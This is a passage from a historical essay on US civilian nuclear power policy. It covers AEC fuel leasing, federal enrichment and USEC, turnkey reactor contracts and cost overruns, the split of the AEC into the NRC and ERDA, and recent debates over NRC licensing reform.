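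This subsidy was easy to miss because the rent roughly covered the government's interest costs. But taxpayers still provided the capital and took the risk that the fuel would lose value, and a private lender would have charged for that risk. The government's investment was also growing. The AEC thought that under the old system it might have had three or four billion dollars invested in reactor fuel by 1980, more than the $2.7 billion its entire operations cost in fiscal year 1964.

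Low rent probably affected which reactors companies chose. Assuming a 12 per cent return on capital, renting instead of buying saved about $30 a year on each kilogram of 3 per cent enriched uranium, but only about $3 on a kilogram of natural uranium. Reactors that ran on natural uranium therefore gained less from the policy, even after accounting for the larger amounts they needed. This helped light-water reactors, which used enriched uranium, though the Navy's research helped them much more. Low rent also gave companies less reason to get as much heat as possible from their fuel, and owners who could get $30 a gram for plutonium had no reason to save it for future reactors.

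The AEC's prices discouraged competitors as well. It charged much less to process used fuel than a private company would have needed to charge, and Albrecht did not expect any company to enter that business before about 1968. The AEC could have avoided most of these effects by charging more, without giving up ownership of the fuel.

### The Private Ownership Act

In March 1963, the AEC asked Congress to end compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel. Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, finds in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (1986) that the AEC was worried about the growing cost to the federal budget. It also thought that utilities would feel more secure if they owned their fuel.

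The military reason for public ownership was also weakening. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced cuts in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the AEC chose four of its fourteen plutonium reactors to close. The government therefore had less need to buy the plutonium that private reactors produced as a by-product.

The AEC and industry representatives supported the bill at hearings in 1963 and 1964, but uranium miners wanted protection from imports. The AEC had been their only significant customer, and its commitments to buy uranium ended in 1970. If utilities could buy their own uranium, they might choose cheaper foreign supplies and pay the AEC to enrich them.

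The AEC offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors until July 1975. Dean McGee, the head of Kerr-McGee, replied that miners could not make long-term plans around a statement of intent. Congress put the restriction into the law without an end date, to apply "to the extent necessary" to keep a viable domestic uranium industry. Montange suggests that supporters preferred this to a tariff or quota because it seemed easier to reconcile with trade agreements. Federal control of enrichment thus gave Congress a way to protect mining companies just as it was giving up government ownership of the fuel.

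Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. The change took almost nine years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Companies could own enriched uranium and plutonium |
| 1 January 1969 | The AEC could enrich customers' own uranium for a fee |
| 31 December 1970 | The AEC stopped offering new fuel leases to power reactors and guaranteeing plutonium purchases |
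| 30 June 1973 | Utilities had to buy their leased fuel or return it |

The AEC expected most utilities to keep leasing until 1969, which was sensible given the low rent. It hoped that competition and the new enrichment service would offset the extra cost of ownership in the 1970s. Companies still needed a licence to possess the material, and exports required an agreement with the importing country's government.

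### Enrichment stays in federal hands

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium 235, and most power reactors need fuel enriched to 2 to 4 per cent. Three federal plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, did all the enrichment in the United States. They used gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. The lighter uranium 235 passes through slightly faster. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that private companies carried out every other stage of making fuel.

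From 1969 a utility could deliver its own uranium and pay for enrichment by the "separative work unit", a measure of the effort needed. To get one kilogram of 3 per cent uranium from a plant that left 0.2 per cent uranium 235 in its waste, the utility had to supply:

(3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.711 − 0.2) ≈ 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium

Enrichment took about 4.3 units of work, which cost $112 at the AEC's price of $26 a unit. The AEC later raised the price to $28.70 and then proposed $32, which would have brought the bill to $138. GAO found that the estimated costs of electricity, other operations, interest and plant improvements had all risen. The utility now owned its uranium, but only the AEC could enrich it in the non-communist world.

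The government lost this monopoly through its own mistakes. In the early 1970s, officials expected nuclear power to grow so fast that the government's enrichment plants could not keep up. According to Montange, the AEC made customers order enrichment long before they needed it, and in 1974 it stopped taking new orders. Foreign governments built their own enrichment plants. The American forecasts were about ten times too high, and utilities stopped ordering reactors in the United States after 1978.

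By 1985 enrichment plants in the non-communist world could supply 41.5 million units of enrichment work a year, but customers wanted only about 22 million. The United States had about three-quarters of the excess capacity. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the American plants, had spent $2.8 billion on a new centrifuge plant and then abandoned it. It also owed the Tennessee Valley Authority more than a billion dollars for electricity it did not use.

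To compete on price, the department proposed to write off about $4 billion of its $7.5 billion investment. The General Accounting Office argued that the write-off would be illegal, because the law now required enrichment prices to recover the government's costs over a reasonable period. Utilities thought the department charged them too much under its new terms, while a taxpayers' group thought it charged too little.

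### Selling the plants, and what followed

In 1992 Congress transferred uranium enrichment to a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). The privatisation law required the government to transfer all of its ownership of USEC to private investors (U.S. Code, 2014). They bought USEC in 1998, thirty-four years after companies gained the right to own nuclear fuel.

The company tried to modernise with centrifuges and lasers but failed. It closed its old plants and went bankrupt, then reorganised as a smaller company called Centrus. The energy writer Matthew Wald argues in the *Breakthrough Journal* that the government should not have asked private investors to take on so much financial and political risk. He points out that governments back the main foreign suppliers.

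USEC's history supports him only in part. It inherited plants that used about ten times as much electricity as centrifuges, and the government had already failed to replace them when it owned them. A deal between Washington and Moscow also made replacing them less urgent. For twenty years from 1993, USEC bought uranium from Soviet weapons, diluted for use in power plants. When the deal ended, American utilities kept buying from Russia, which had about 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. In 2024 Congress set a timetable for banning these imports, with some exceptions.

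New reactor companies face a bigger shortage. Many of their designs need uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, while current reactors use about 5 per cent. The main difficulty is that suppliers do not want to build plants for reactors that may never exist, and reactor companies cannot operate without fuel. The extra enrichment is a smaller problem, since going from natural uranium to 5 per cent takes more work than going from 5 to 20.

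The federal government has therefore become both a supplier and a customer again. Congress provided $2.72 billion to support enrichment, and in December 2024 the Department of Energy chose six companies from which it could buy enriched uranium. In April 2025 the department made its first conditional promises of higher-enriched fuel to five reactor and fuel companies, including TerraPower and Kairos Power. In January 2026 it awarded $900 million each to a Centrus subsidiary and a newer company, General Matter, to produce this fuel, and the same amount to French-owned Orano to produce ordinary reactor fuel. New enrichment plants take years to build, and until they open, the department's decisions about who gets fuel will affect which new reactors can start first.

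## Turnkey contracts and the rush of orders in the 1960s

By 1962 the AEC had subsidised plants, shared its research and rented out fuel cheaply, yet utilities ordered only one power reactor in 1961 and one in 1962. Electricity from the small demonstration plants cost too much. Engineers expected large light-water reactors to be much cheaper per kilowatt, but no utility wanted to risk building the first one. Utilities began ordering them after General Electric and Westinghouse took on most of the risk themselves.

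### A plant at a fixed price

A utility building a power station normally hired engineers and contractors and paid whatever the work cost. Under a turnkey contract, the manufacturer delivered a finished plant at a price fixed in advance. Burness, Montgomery and Quirk (1979), in *The turnkey era in nuclear power*, explain that the manufacturer was responsible for design, construction, testing and meeting the regulator's requirements. If wages rose faster than expected or the AEC asked for more safety equipment, the manufacturer paid the extra cost.

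Westinghouse sold the first two large plants under turnkey contracts, Connecticut Yankee in December 1962 and San Onofre a month later, both with federal research aid. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) estimates that the plants cost the utilities about $180 per kilowatt of capacity after the aid. A coal plant cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt.

On 12 December 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt boiling-water reactor from General Electric for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. Walker and Wellock give the price as $66 million, or $128 per kilowatt. Montgomery and Quirk give $132 per kilowatt, which would fit a rating of 500 megawatts. The project had no federal subsidy, and General Electric won the order over Westinghouse and the makers of coal plants.

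A rough calculation shows why the lower price mattered. If a utility needed 16 per cent a year to cover its investment and ran its plant at 80 per cent of capacity, every $10 per kilowatt of construction cost added about 0.23 mills to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. In 1969, fuel for new nuclear plants cost about 0.9 mills per kilowatt-hour less than fuel for new coal plants. Electricity from a reactor built at $180 per kilowatt would have cost more than electricity from a coal plant built at $130, because the extra $50 added 1.1 mills. At $132, the reactor's electricity would have been cheaper by nearly the full fuel saving.

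Jersey Central was more cautious. According to Holl and colleagues, it expected the plant to become cheaper than a conventional one within five years of starting up. Still, it was the first American utility to choose a reactor on cost alone, and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told President Johnson that this was an "economic breakthrough".

The buyer kept some of the risk. The turnkey price could rise with inflation and generally left out interest during construction. The utility also had to run the plant for decades, while the manufacturer had a reason to install cheap parts that might cost more to operate. General Electric also took on part of the operating risk at some plants, including Oyster Creek, by guaranteeing fuel prices for up to twelve years.

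### What the manufacturers lost

Montgomery and Quirk count thirteen turnkey plants ordered between December 1962 and mid-1966. To estimate the manufacturers' losses, they subtracted the cost each utility reported from an AEC contractor's estimate of what the plant had really cost to build.

| Plant | Manufacturer | Cost reported by utility ($ million) | Estimated cost to build ($ million) | Estimated loss ($ million) |
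|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster Creek | General Electric | 91 | 170 | 79 |
| Dresden 2 and 3 | General Electric | 230 | 413 | 183 |
| Millstone | General Electric | 97 | 182 | 85 |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | General Electric | 250 | 448 | 198 |
| Monticello | General Electric | 105 | 168 | 63 |
| San Onofre | Westinghouse | 97 | 131 | 34 |
| Ginna | Westinghouse | 83 | 161 | 78 |
| Robinson | Westinghouse | 78 | 179 | 101 |
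| Point Beach 1 and 2 | Westinghouse | 128 | 329 | 201 |
| Connecticut Yankee | Westinghouse | 92 | 149 | 57 |
| **Total** | | **1,251** | **2,330** | **1,079** |

On these figures, the utilities paid only 54 per cent of what their plants cost. But the building costs are estimates from a computer model, and Montgomery and Quirk call the losses educated guesses at best. A Westinghouse executive said that San Onofre had made a good profit and Connecticut Yankee a modest one, while the model gives a combined loss of $91 million for the two plants. Letters from executives at the two manufacturers put the total loss at around $1 billion, but Walker and Wellock say only that it ran into the hundreds of millions.

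General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek. By one account, its engineers thought they would learn enough to break even if they sold two more plants like it, and Westinghouse then had to match the price. Philip Sporn, the power company head who had pressed the AEC for reactor data in the 1940s, warned in 1964 that competition might lead a manufacturer to take a risk it could not afford to repeat.

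Montgomery and Quirk doubt that this explains most of the loss. Westinghouse blamed its overruns on labour costs, falling productivity, licensing costs and the environmental movement. These problems became serious only after the companies stopped offering turnkey terms. Labour costs, for example, rose about 30 per cent a year from 1967, compared with 5 per cent before. General Electric probably planned to take a small loss, but its actual loss was large.

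The two companies had in effect paid for their own demonstration programme. Even if they lost only half as much as the table suggests, they spent more than twenty-five times the $20 million that the Joint Committee had set aside in 1962 to help utilities build large light-water plants. They had more reason to pay than a utility did, since they would profit from later sales if the design worked.

### Orders without the guarantee

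General Electric announced in June 1966 that it would stop selling complete plants at a fixed price in the United States. Westinghouse stopped at about the same time, though it did not say so formally until 1971. Utilities still ordered more reactors than ever, in what Sporn called the "great bandwagon market". They ordered none in 1964, seven in 1965, twenty-one in 1966, mostly after June, and thirty-one in 1967. Nuclear plants made up 17 per cent of the generating capacity that utilities bought in 1965 and 49 per cent in 1967.

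Utilities based their cost estimates on turnkey prices, which did not reflect what the manufacturers were spending. In 1967 General Electric admitted in its annual report that commitments made to win customers were still hurting its earnings, and the president of the National Coal Association pointed out what this implied about the real cost of reactors. But San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee seemed to be going well, and no utility had yet finished a large reactor on ordinary terms.

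The utilities also had sound reasons to buy. The cost of building coal plants was rising by 15 per cent or more a year, and public concern about air pollution could make them even more expensive. Agreements to share power with neighbouring companies made it easier to use the output of a very large plant.

Regulation made the risk easier for utilities to accept. State commissions set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's costs and give it a return on its investment, so an expensive plant could even increase its profits. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, calls this a de facto insurance policy for utilities trying an experimental technology. Utilities weren't fully protected, because a commission could refuse a price increase. But much of the risk that the manufacturers had carried now fell on electricity customers, who had no say in the contracts.

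The new plants were also much bigger. When the boom began, the largest reactor selling power was Indian Point, at 255 megawatts according to Holl and colleagues. Between 1963 and Oyster Creek's startup in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for thirty-eight reactors larger than it, twenty-eight of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Manufacturers had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, with good results at first, but by the late 1960s the biggest coal plants were having problems too. "We hoped the new machines would run just like the old ones," one utility executive complained.

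### Too many applications and a new danger

The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had more than four times as much to do. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 12 months for companies that applied in 1966 to 38 months for those that applied in 1970, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

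Opponents of nuclear power caused some of the delay by contesting applications. But Montgomery and Quirk found that waiting times also rose for applications that nobody contested, from about 9 months in 1966 to 28 in 1970. The staff had too many applications, and the plants were harder to assess.

The larger reactors created a new safety problem. The AEC's 1962 siting criteria assumed that the containment would hold even if the fuel melted, but in 1966 the ACRS warned that this might not be true of the new plants. A larger core gave off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the reactor vessel and then the concrete floor, or cause an explosion that broke the building open. Engineers called the first possibility the China syndrome because the fuel would sink into the ground, as if toward China.

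In October 1967, a task force led by William Ergen, a former ACRS member, reported that a meltdown was unlikely but could breach the containment building if the emergency cooling failed. The AEC could no longer treat the building as an independent last defence. It now relied mainly on the emergency core cooling system, which was supposed to flood an overheating core with water, but it had very little evidence about how well the system would work.

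In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break that had caused the simulated accident. The result showed that engineers could not reliably predict what would happen in such an accident, several years after the AEC had begun approving large plants. It did not prove that full-size systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. In June 1971 the AEC issued temporary rules that limited how hot reactors could run, so some would have to produce less power.

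### What the plants cost

The table compares utilities' first estimates with the cost of the plants they had finished by January 1977. Montgomery and Quirk used the estimated cost of building turnkey plants, so the early figures are not artificially low. The waiting times are for companies that applied for a permit in the year shown.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Average months to get a construction permit | First estimate ($ per kW) | Cost of finished plants ($ per kW) | Finished cost ÷ estimate |
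|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 7.5 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | 21 | 11.9 | 125 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 31 | 13.5 | 150 | 365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | 16 | 27.2 | 155 | 460 | 3.0 |
| 1969 | 8 | 23.5 | 205 | No figure | |
| 1970 | 15 | 38.4 | 220 | No figure | |

The overruns were even worse than this suggests, because the cheapest plants of each year tended to be finished first. By April 1976 utilities expected the unfinished reactors from 1969 to cost an average of $701 per kilowatt, more than three times their first estimate.

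Costs kept rising in the 1980s. An article in Multinational Monitor (1986) put the cost of a typical 1,000-megawatt plant at $3 billion, compared with $150 million to $200 million in the early 1970s, a sixfold increase after inflation. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the early plants were sold under turnkey contracts and cost their builders nearly twice what the customers paid. The true increase may have been three- or fourfold, which was still ruinous for a utility that had planned for much less.

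### Why costs rose

Some of the increase came from bad estimates. In 1968 the AEC published an estimate of $135 per kilowatt for a 1,000-megawatt plant. The AEC had left out some materials, used an unrealistically low interest rate and assumed no inflation. Its next estimate, in June 1969, was $250 per kilowatt.

Inflation and interest rates were important, but they explain only part of the rise in reactor costs. The cost per kilowatt of new reactors rose by 136 per cent between 1972 and 1976. Montgomery and Quirk calculate that it would have risen by about 60 per cent if it had followed general construction prices and interest rates. The 1976 plants therefore cost almost 50 per cent more than these two causes can explain.

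For the years before 1970, Montgomery and Quirk mainly blame bottlenecks. Manufacturers and builders could not keep up with so many orders at once. A 1970 survey in *Electrical World* found labour trouble at 28 plants, licensing delays at 25 and late delivery of reactor vessels at 21.

After 1970 they put most of the blame on changing rules. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a plant, and by October 1972 *Electrical World* estimated that 48 plants had been delayed since the decision. An AEC study attributed $90 million of the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant ordered in 1973 to safety and environmental changes made in the previous two years. Delays also raised costs because utilities paid interest on plants that were not yet earning anything. The time from application to commercial operation grew from five years for plants finished in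 1967 to nine for those finished in 1976.

In 1974, Irvin Bupp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further and concluded that opponents had used licensing to drive up the price of nuclear power. They had found that plants with long licensing reviews cost more, while the time spent on site made no significant difference. The finding about reviews is useful, but it does not establish that opponents drove up the price. A larger or less familiar plant could take longer to review and also cost more to build, and the AEC was slow even with uncontested applications.

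The AEC tightened its cooling requirements largely because the new reactors were much larger, and it did so while dozens of them were under construction. If utilities had let the first large plants run for a few years before ordering more, engineers could have found many of the problems during design instead of in half-built plants.

In most industries, costs fall as companies gain experience. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "reverse learning curve" in nuclear construction, where later plants took longer to build and cost more. By the time the first full-scale plants were running, utilities had ordered another 70,000 megawatts, so they could not learn from those plants before buying. About half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one. Larger plants cost less per kilowatt if they took no longer to build, but they usually took long enough to erase the saving. Gillespie and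 colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed to the delays, and nobody seems to have separated the causes convincingly.

### The cancellations

Despite high costs, reactor orders rose again, to 38 in 1972 and 37 in 1973, as coal became more expensive and clean-air rules made coal plants harder to build. Orders then fell to four in 1975 and three in 1976. Utilities cancelled 39 reactors between 1970 and 1976, 23 of them before the NRC took over licensing in January 1975.

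Some utilities, including companies in Florida and Iowa, switched to coal as early as 1972 because of nuclear costs and delays. Others ran short of money. A Georgia utility postponed two reactors in 1973 after the state refused to let it raise prices. Then higher energy prices and a recession sharply slowed the growth in demand for electricity. In 1974 utilities delayed about 36 per cent of the reactors under construction by an average of two years, usually by choice.

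Falling demand probably did more than competition from coal to cause the cancellations of the mid-1970s. Reactors completed in 1973 produced electricity in 1974 for 14.6 mills per kilowatt-hour, including construction costs, compared with 18.4 mills for new coal plants. But reactors still on order would be much more expensive, and a utility that no longer needed the power had little reason to start a nine-year project. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the nuclear era was "drawing to a close".

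### Did a better reactor lose?

Nearly all these plants were light-water reactors, and some economists think the industry chose the wrong design. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that light water won largely because the Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it extensively. The paper relies on a theory of technologies that improve as more people use them. Each light-water plant gave engineers more experience and suppliers more business, which made the next one cheaper or less risky than a plant of another type. A small early lead could therefore become permanent, an effect economists call technological lock-in, even if another design would have been better with the same investment.

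The turnkey contracts fit this theory well. General Electric and Westinghouse both sold light-water reactors, and their fixed prices gave utilities a guarantee that few suppliers of other designs could match. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International supports Cowan. It argues that light water was not the obvious choice over gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors, and that the reasons for choosing it were largely non-technical.

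Gillespie and colleagues argue instead that other designs failed in the United States mainly because light-water reactors were the cheapest and most reliable in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. An article in the Breakthrough Journal adds that utilities could buy conventional reactors at competitive prices from established suppliers, so they had little reason to pay for the first plant of another type.

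These replies do not really refute Cowan. Light-water reactors entered the AEC's trials after years of naval research, and he would expect that head start to produce better results. Having established suppliers is also one of the advantages that produce lock-in.

It is much harder to show that the winning design was inferior, because no American company built enough plants of another type to find out what they would have cost with practice. The Fort St. Vrain gas-cooled reactor, ordered in 1965, gives little reason to think they would have been cheaper. Its estimated cost rose from $209 per kilowatt in January 1967 to $694 in January 1975, while the finished plants among those ordered in 1965 averaged $240. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Fort St. Vrain was the first large plant of its kind. Labour shortages, high interest rates and long reviews would have raised the cost of any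 large reactor, and a different design would not have stopped utilities from ordering dozens of plants before the first ones had run.

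## One agency as promoter and regulator

Throughout the reactor boom of the 1960s, the AEC tried to persuade utilities to order reactors while also deciding whether those reactors were safe. Congress had given it both jobs in 1954, and it kept them until January 1975. By then critics saw this dual role as the agency's worst fault. President Donald Trump's administration has since made nearly the opposite complaint, that the separate safety regulator Congress created in 1974 stopped the country from building nuclear plants.

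### How the two jobs conflicted

In 1955 the AEC made one office, the Division of Civilian Application under Harold Price, responsible for writing the licensing rules, reviewing applications and encouraging companies to enter the business. Price's staff relied partly on engineers from the AEC's own reactor programme for technical advice. Chairman Lewis Strauss wanted rules that protected the public without putting unnecessary limits on private firms. This was a reasonable aim, but engineers did not yet know which limits were necessary.

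The Joint Committee made the conflict worse. Its Democrats attacked the AEC for hiding safety advice about the Fermi reactor, but they also pressed it to get more reactors built.

Walker and Wellock argue that the AEC considered promotion more urgent than safety, though not more important. If no utility ordered a reactor, everyone could see the failure at once, while an unsolved safety problem might never cause an accident. Officials therefore found it easier to assume that research would answer a safety question than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. This explains the Fermi permit better than bad faith does. The conflict between promoting and regulating could thus distort the judgment even of people who took safety seriously. Many of the AEC's regulators did, and they often imposed requirements that the industry opposed.

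### Why the AEC kept both jobs

After the Fermi permit, Senator Clinton Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Their concern was reasonable, because engineers learned about reactor safety largely by designing and running reactors. But two agencies could have shared the national laboratories, so the same five commissioners did not need to both judge applications and be responsible for the industry's growth.

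The AEC separated promotion from regulation in stages. In 1957 it moved industrial promotion to another office and put Price in charge of a Division of Licensing and Regulation. He still reported to the general manager, who also supervised reactor development. In 1961 the AEC made him director of regulation, reporting directly to the commissioners. It also studied a complete separation that year and decided it was premature, according to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, a briefing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025).

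Price's reviewers no longer reported to someone who was also responsible for building reactors. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and regulation, and they decided how much to spend on safety research and how much on new reactors.

### Warm water and Calvert Cliffs

In the late 1960s critics attacked the AEC over the heat that nuclear plants released into rivers and lakes. A power station that takes in cooling water usually returns it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish. Nuclear plants released more of this heat than coal plants because they used steam less efficiently. The AEC said the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed extending its powers, the AEC opposed this unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear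 power at a disadvantage. The demand for equal treatment was fair, but an agency responsible only for safety would have had less reason to make it.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC's rules for applying it, proposed that December, were narrow in three ways:

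- The AEC would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and make none of its own.
- Licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if somebody at the hearing raised them.
- No licensing case would include such a review until March 1971.

Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC, writing that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC itself now had to weigh the environmental harm from each plant.

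Calvert Cliffs is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than critics often suggest. The AEC feared that environmental reviews would slow licensing, but its staff were also overwhelmed with applications and wanted to concentrate on radiation. An overworked regulator focused on radiation might have made the same mistake even if it had no duty to promote nuclear power.

James Schlesinger, a budget official who became AEC chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting in Florida not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said promotion had been justified while the industry was starting, but the AEC should now act mainly as a referee. No chairman had said this before, though the law still gave him the jobs of both promoter and regulator.

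### The core cooling hearings

The AEC's handling of emergency cooling showed the conflict more clearly. Since the early 1960s it had planned to build LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho, to study what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. Weak management, design changes and budget cuts delayed the project. The AEC also moved money from LOFT and other light-water reactor research to fast breeders, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff and the ACRS. Chairman Glenn Seaborg called the breeder "a priority national goal" while utilities were ordering dozens of light-water reactors.

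After the small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about emergency cooling, Price gave a task force a month to report. For the first time, Seaborg asked the White House budget office for more money for light-water safety research. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were demanding faster licences, and Seaborg was trying to win Nixon's support for the breeder. The commissioners decided to issue temporary cooling rules before the task force had finished.

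The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in June 1971 that engineers could not predict the cooling systems' performance accurately enough to base licences on their predictions.

The AEC decided to settle the question for all reactors in one set of public hearings, so that opponents could not raise it again in each licensing case. The hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript filled more than 22,000 pages and showed the public how much the AEC's experts disagreed.

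In December 1973 the AEC announced its final rule. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,260 to 1,200 degrees Celsius). It also limited how much of the metal could oxidise, because oxidised tubes become brittle and might shatter when cold water hits them.

Walker and Wellock call the changes small but important. Such small changes after a long hearing suggest that the temporary rules had not been reckless. The AEC made worse mistakes when it neglected the research that could have answered the question earlier and then hid a result that might slow licensing. In both cases, its plans for more reactors influenced how it handled a safety problem.

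### Congress divides the AEC

By 1973 even the AEC's regulators wanted a separate agency. L. Manning Muntzing, the director of regulation, told Congress that nearly everyone who had studied the problem agreed, and that the time had come. Critics who compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse wanted the split to make regulation stricter, while supporters of nuclear power wanted it to speed up approvals. After the Arab oil embargo that October, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

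President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Licensing went to the new NRC, and most of the AEC's other work, including reactor development and weapons, went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, and the second became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the break-up by historians at the NRC and the department, records that both successors survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

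Victor Gilinsky worked on the AEC's regulatory staff and became one of the first NRC commissioners. At the NRC's fiftieth anniversary, he recalled that combining promoters with regulators "didn't work well" and that the promoters had been the dominant group, according to Energy Central's *NRC 50 Will Nuclear Regulation Advance*. At the NRC, nobody responsible for building reactors could overrule the commissioners on safety.

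### Did a separate regulator stop nuclear building?

In May 2025 the White House blamed the NRC's "overly risk-averse culture" for its failure to license new reactors. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), pointed out that only two reactors had both begun construction and entered commercial operation since 1978. That July, Josh Smith of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told a House subcommittee that regulatory failures were holding back the industry (Smith, *The New Atomic Age*, 2025).

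The number of completed reactors is correct, but the timing does not support the explanation. The early figures below come from the order and cancellation counts above, and the later ones from Walker and Wellock and from Ponangi and Lutz.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970 to 1974 | Utilities cancelled 23 reactors |
| 1972 and 1973 | Utilities ordered 75 reactors |
| January 1975 | The NRC took over licensing |
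| 1975 and 1976 | Utilities ordered 7 reactors and cancelled 16 |
| 1978 | Utilities placed their last orders of the century |
| March 1979 | Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island |
| 1980 to 1989 | The NRC licensed more than 40 reactors for full power |
| By 2025 | The NRC had issued 14 combined licences, and companies had finished two of the reactors |

The NRC is unlikely to have caused the sudden fall in reactor orders in its first year, since it began with the AEC's staff and rules. Cancellations became more frequent after it opened, but utilities had already begun delaying reactors in 1974, as growth in demand slowed.

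A more convincing version of the charge is that regulators refused few licences but made reactors too expensive. Changing rules did raise costs in the early 1970s, but the AEC made those changes, some under court order, while it still had a duty to promote nuclear power. That duty had not kept regulation cheap or predictable, so losing it is a poor explanation for what followed.

Orders for nuclear plants had already stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the accident made a recovery much harder. It began when a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Over five days about 144,000 people left the area. A survey afterwards found, for the first time, that more people opposed building new nuclear plants than supported it.

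The accident was also a failure for a regulator whose only job was safety. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. Separating regulation from promotion had removed one reason to neglect safety, but the NRC, like the AEC before it, still concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small failures.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, and granted the next full-power licence that August, to a reactor in Virginia. The agency also required better training for operators, put at least two inspectors at each site and made utilities plan to evacuate people within ten miles. These rules probably added to the cost of plants already under construction, although the NRC later licensed most of those it reviewed.

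New York State did more than the NRC to keep the finished Shoreham reactor on Long Island from running. The NRC granted Shoreham a low-power licence, but the state refused to help plan an evacuation because it considered one impossible. The plant never opened commercially. Although states could not set safety rules for reactors, the NRC could not force them to take part in emergency planning.

The best evidence that permission alone was not enough is that companies obtained combined licences for twelve reactors they did not finish. But counting licences leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a slow and costly review. The owners of the two Vogtle reactors in Georgia applied in March 2008 and waited almost four years for their licences. A faster review might have encouraged more applications, though much of Vogtle's seven-year delay came during construction.

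### New instructions for the NRC

Congress had begun to push the NRC towards faster licensing before Trump's order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, signed by President Joe Biden, gave the agency more freedom in hiring and budgeting and required it to improve its rules for advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. According to the NRC's summary of its first fifty years, its new mission is to protect the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology through efficient and reliable regulation.

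This does not make the NRC a promoter of the industry, as the AEC was. The NRC does not build reactors or award subsidies, and it has no duty to find customers. A regulator can also remove pointless requirements without lowering safety.

Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He ordered the NRC to completely revise its rules and set 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. He also made it national policy to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Deadlines and targets could give the NRC a milder form of the AEC's problem, because a late licence is obvious immediately, while a mistake in a safety review may stay hidden for years.

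The agency began this work with a reduced staff, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025), and for a time without a chairman. In February 2026 it announced a reorganisation to speed up decisions. A year after the order was issued, the NRC (2026) credited the order with a series of licensing firsts and said the agency had become faster "without sacrificing safety".

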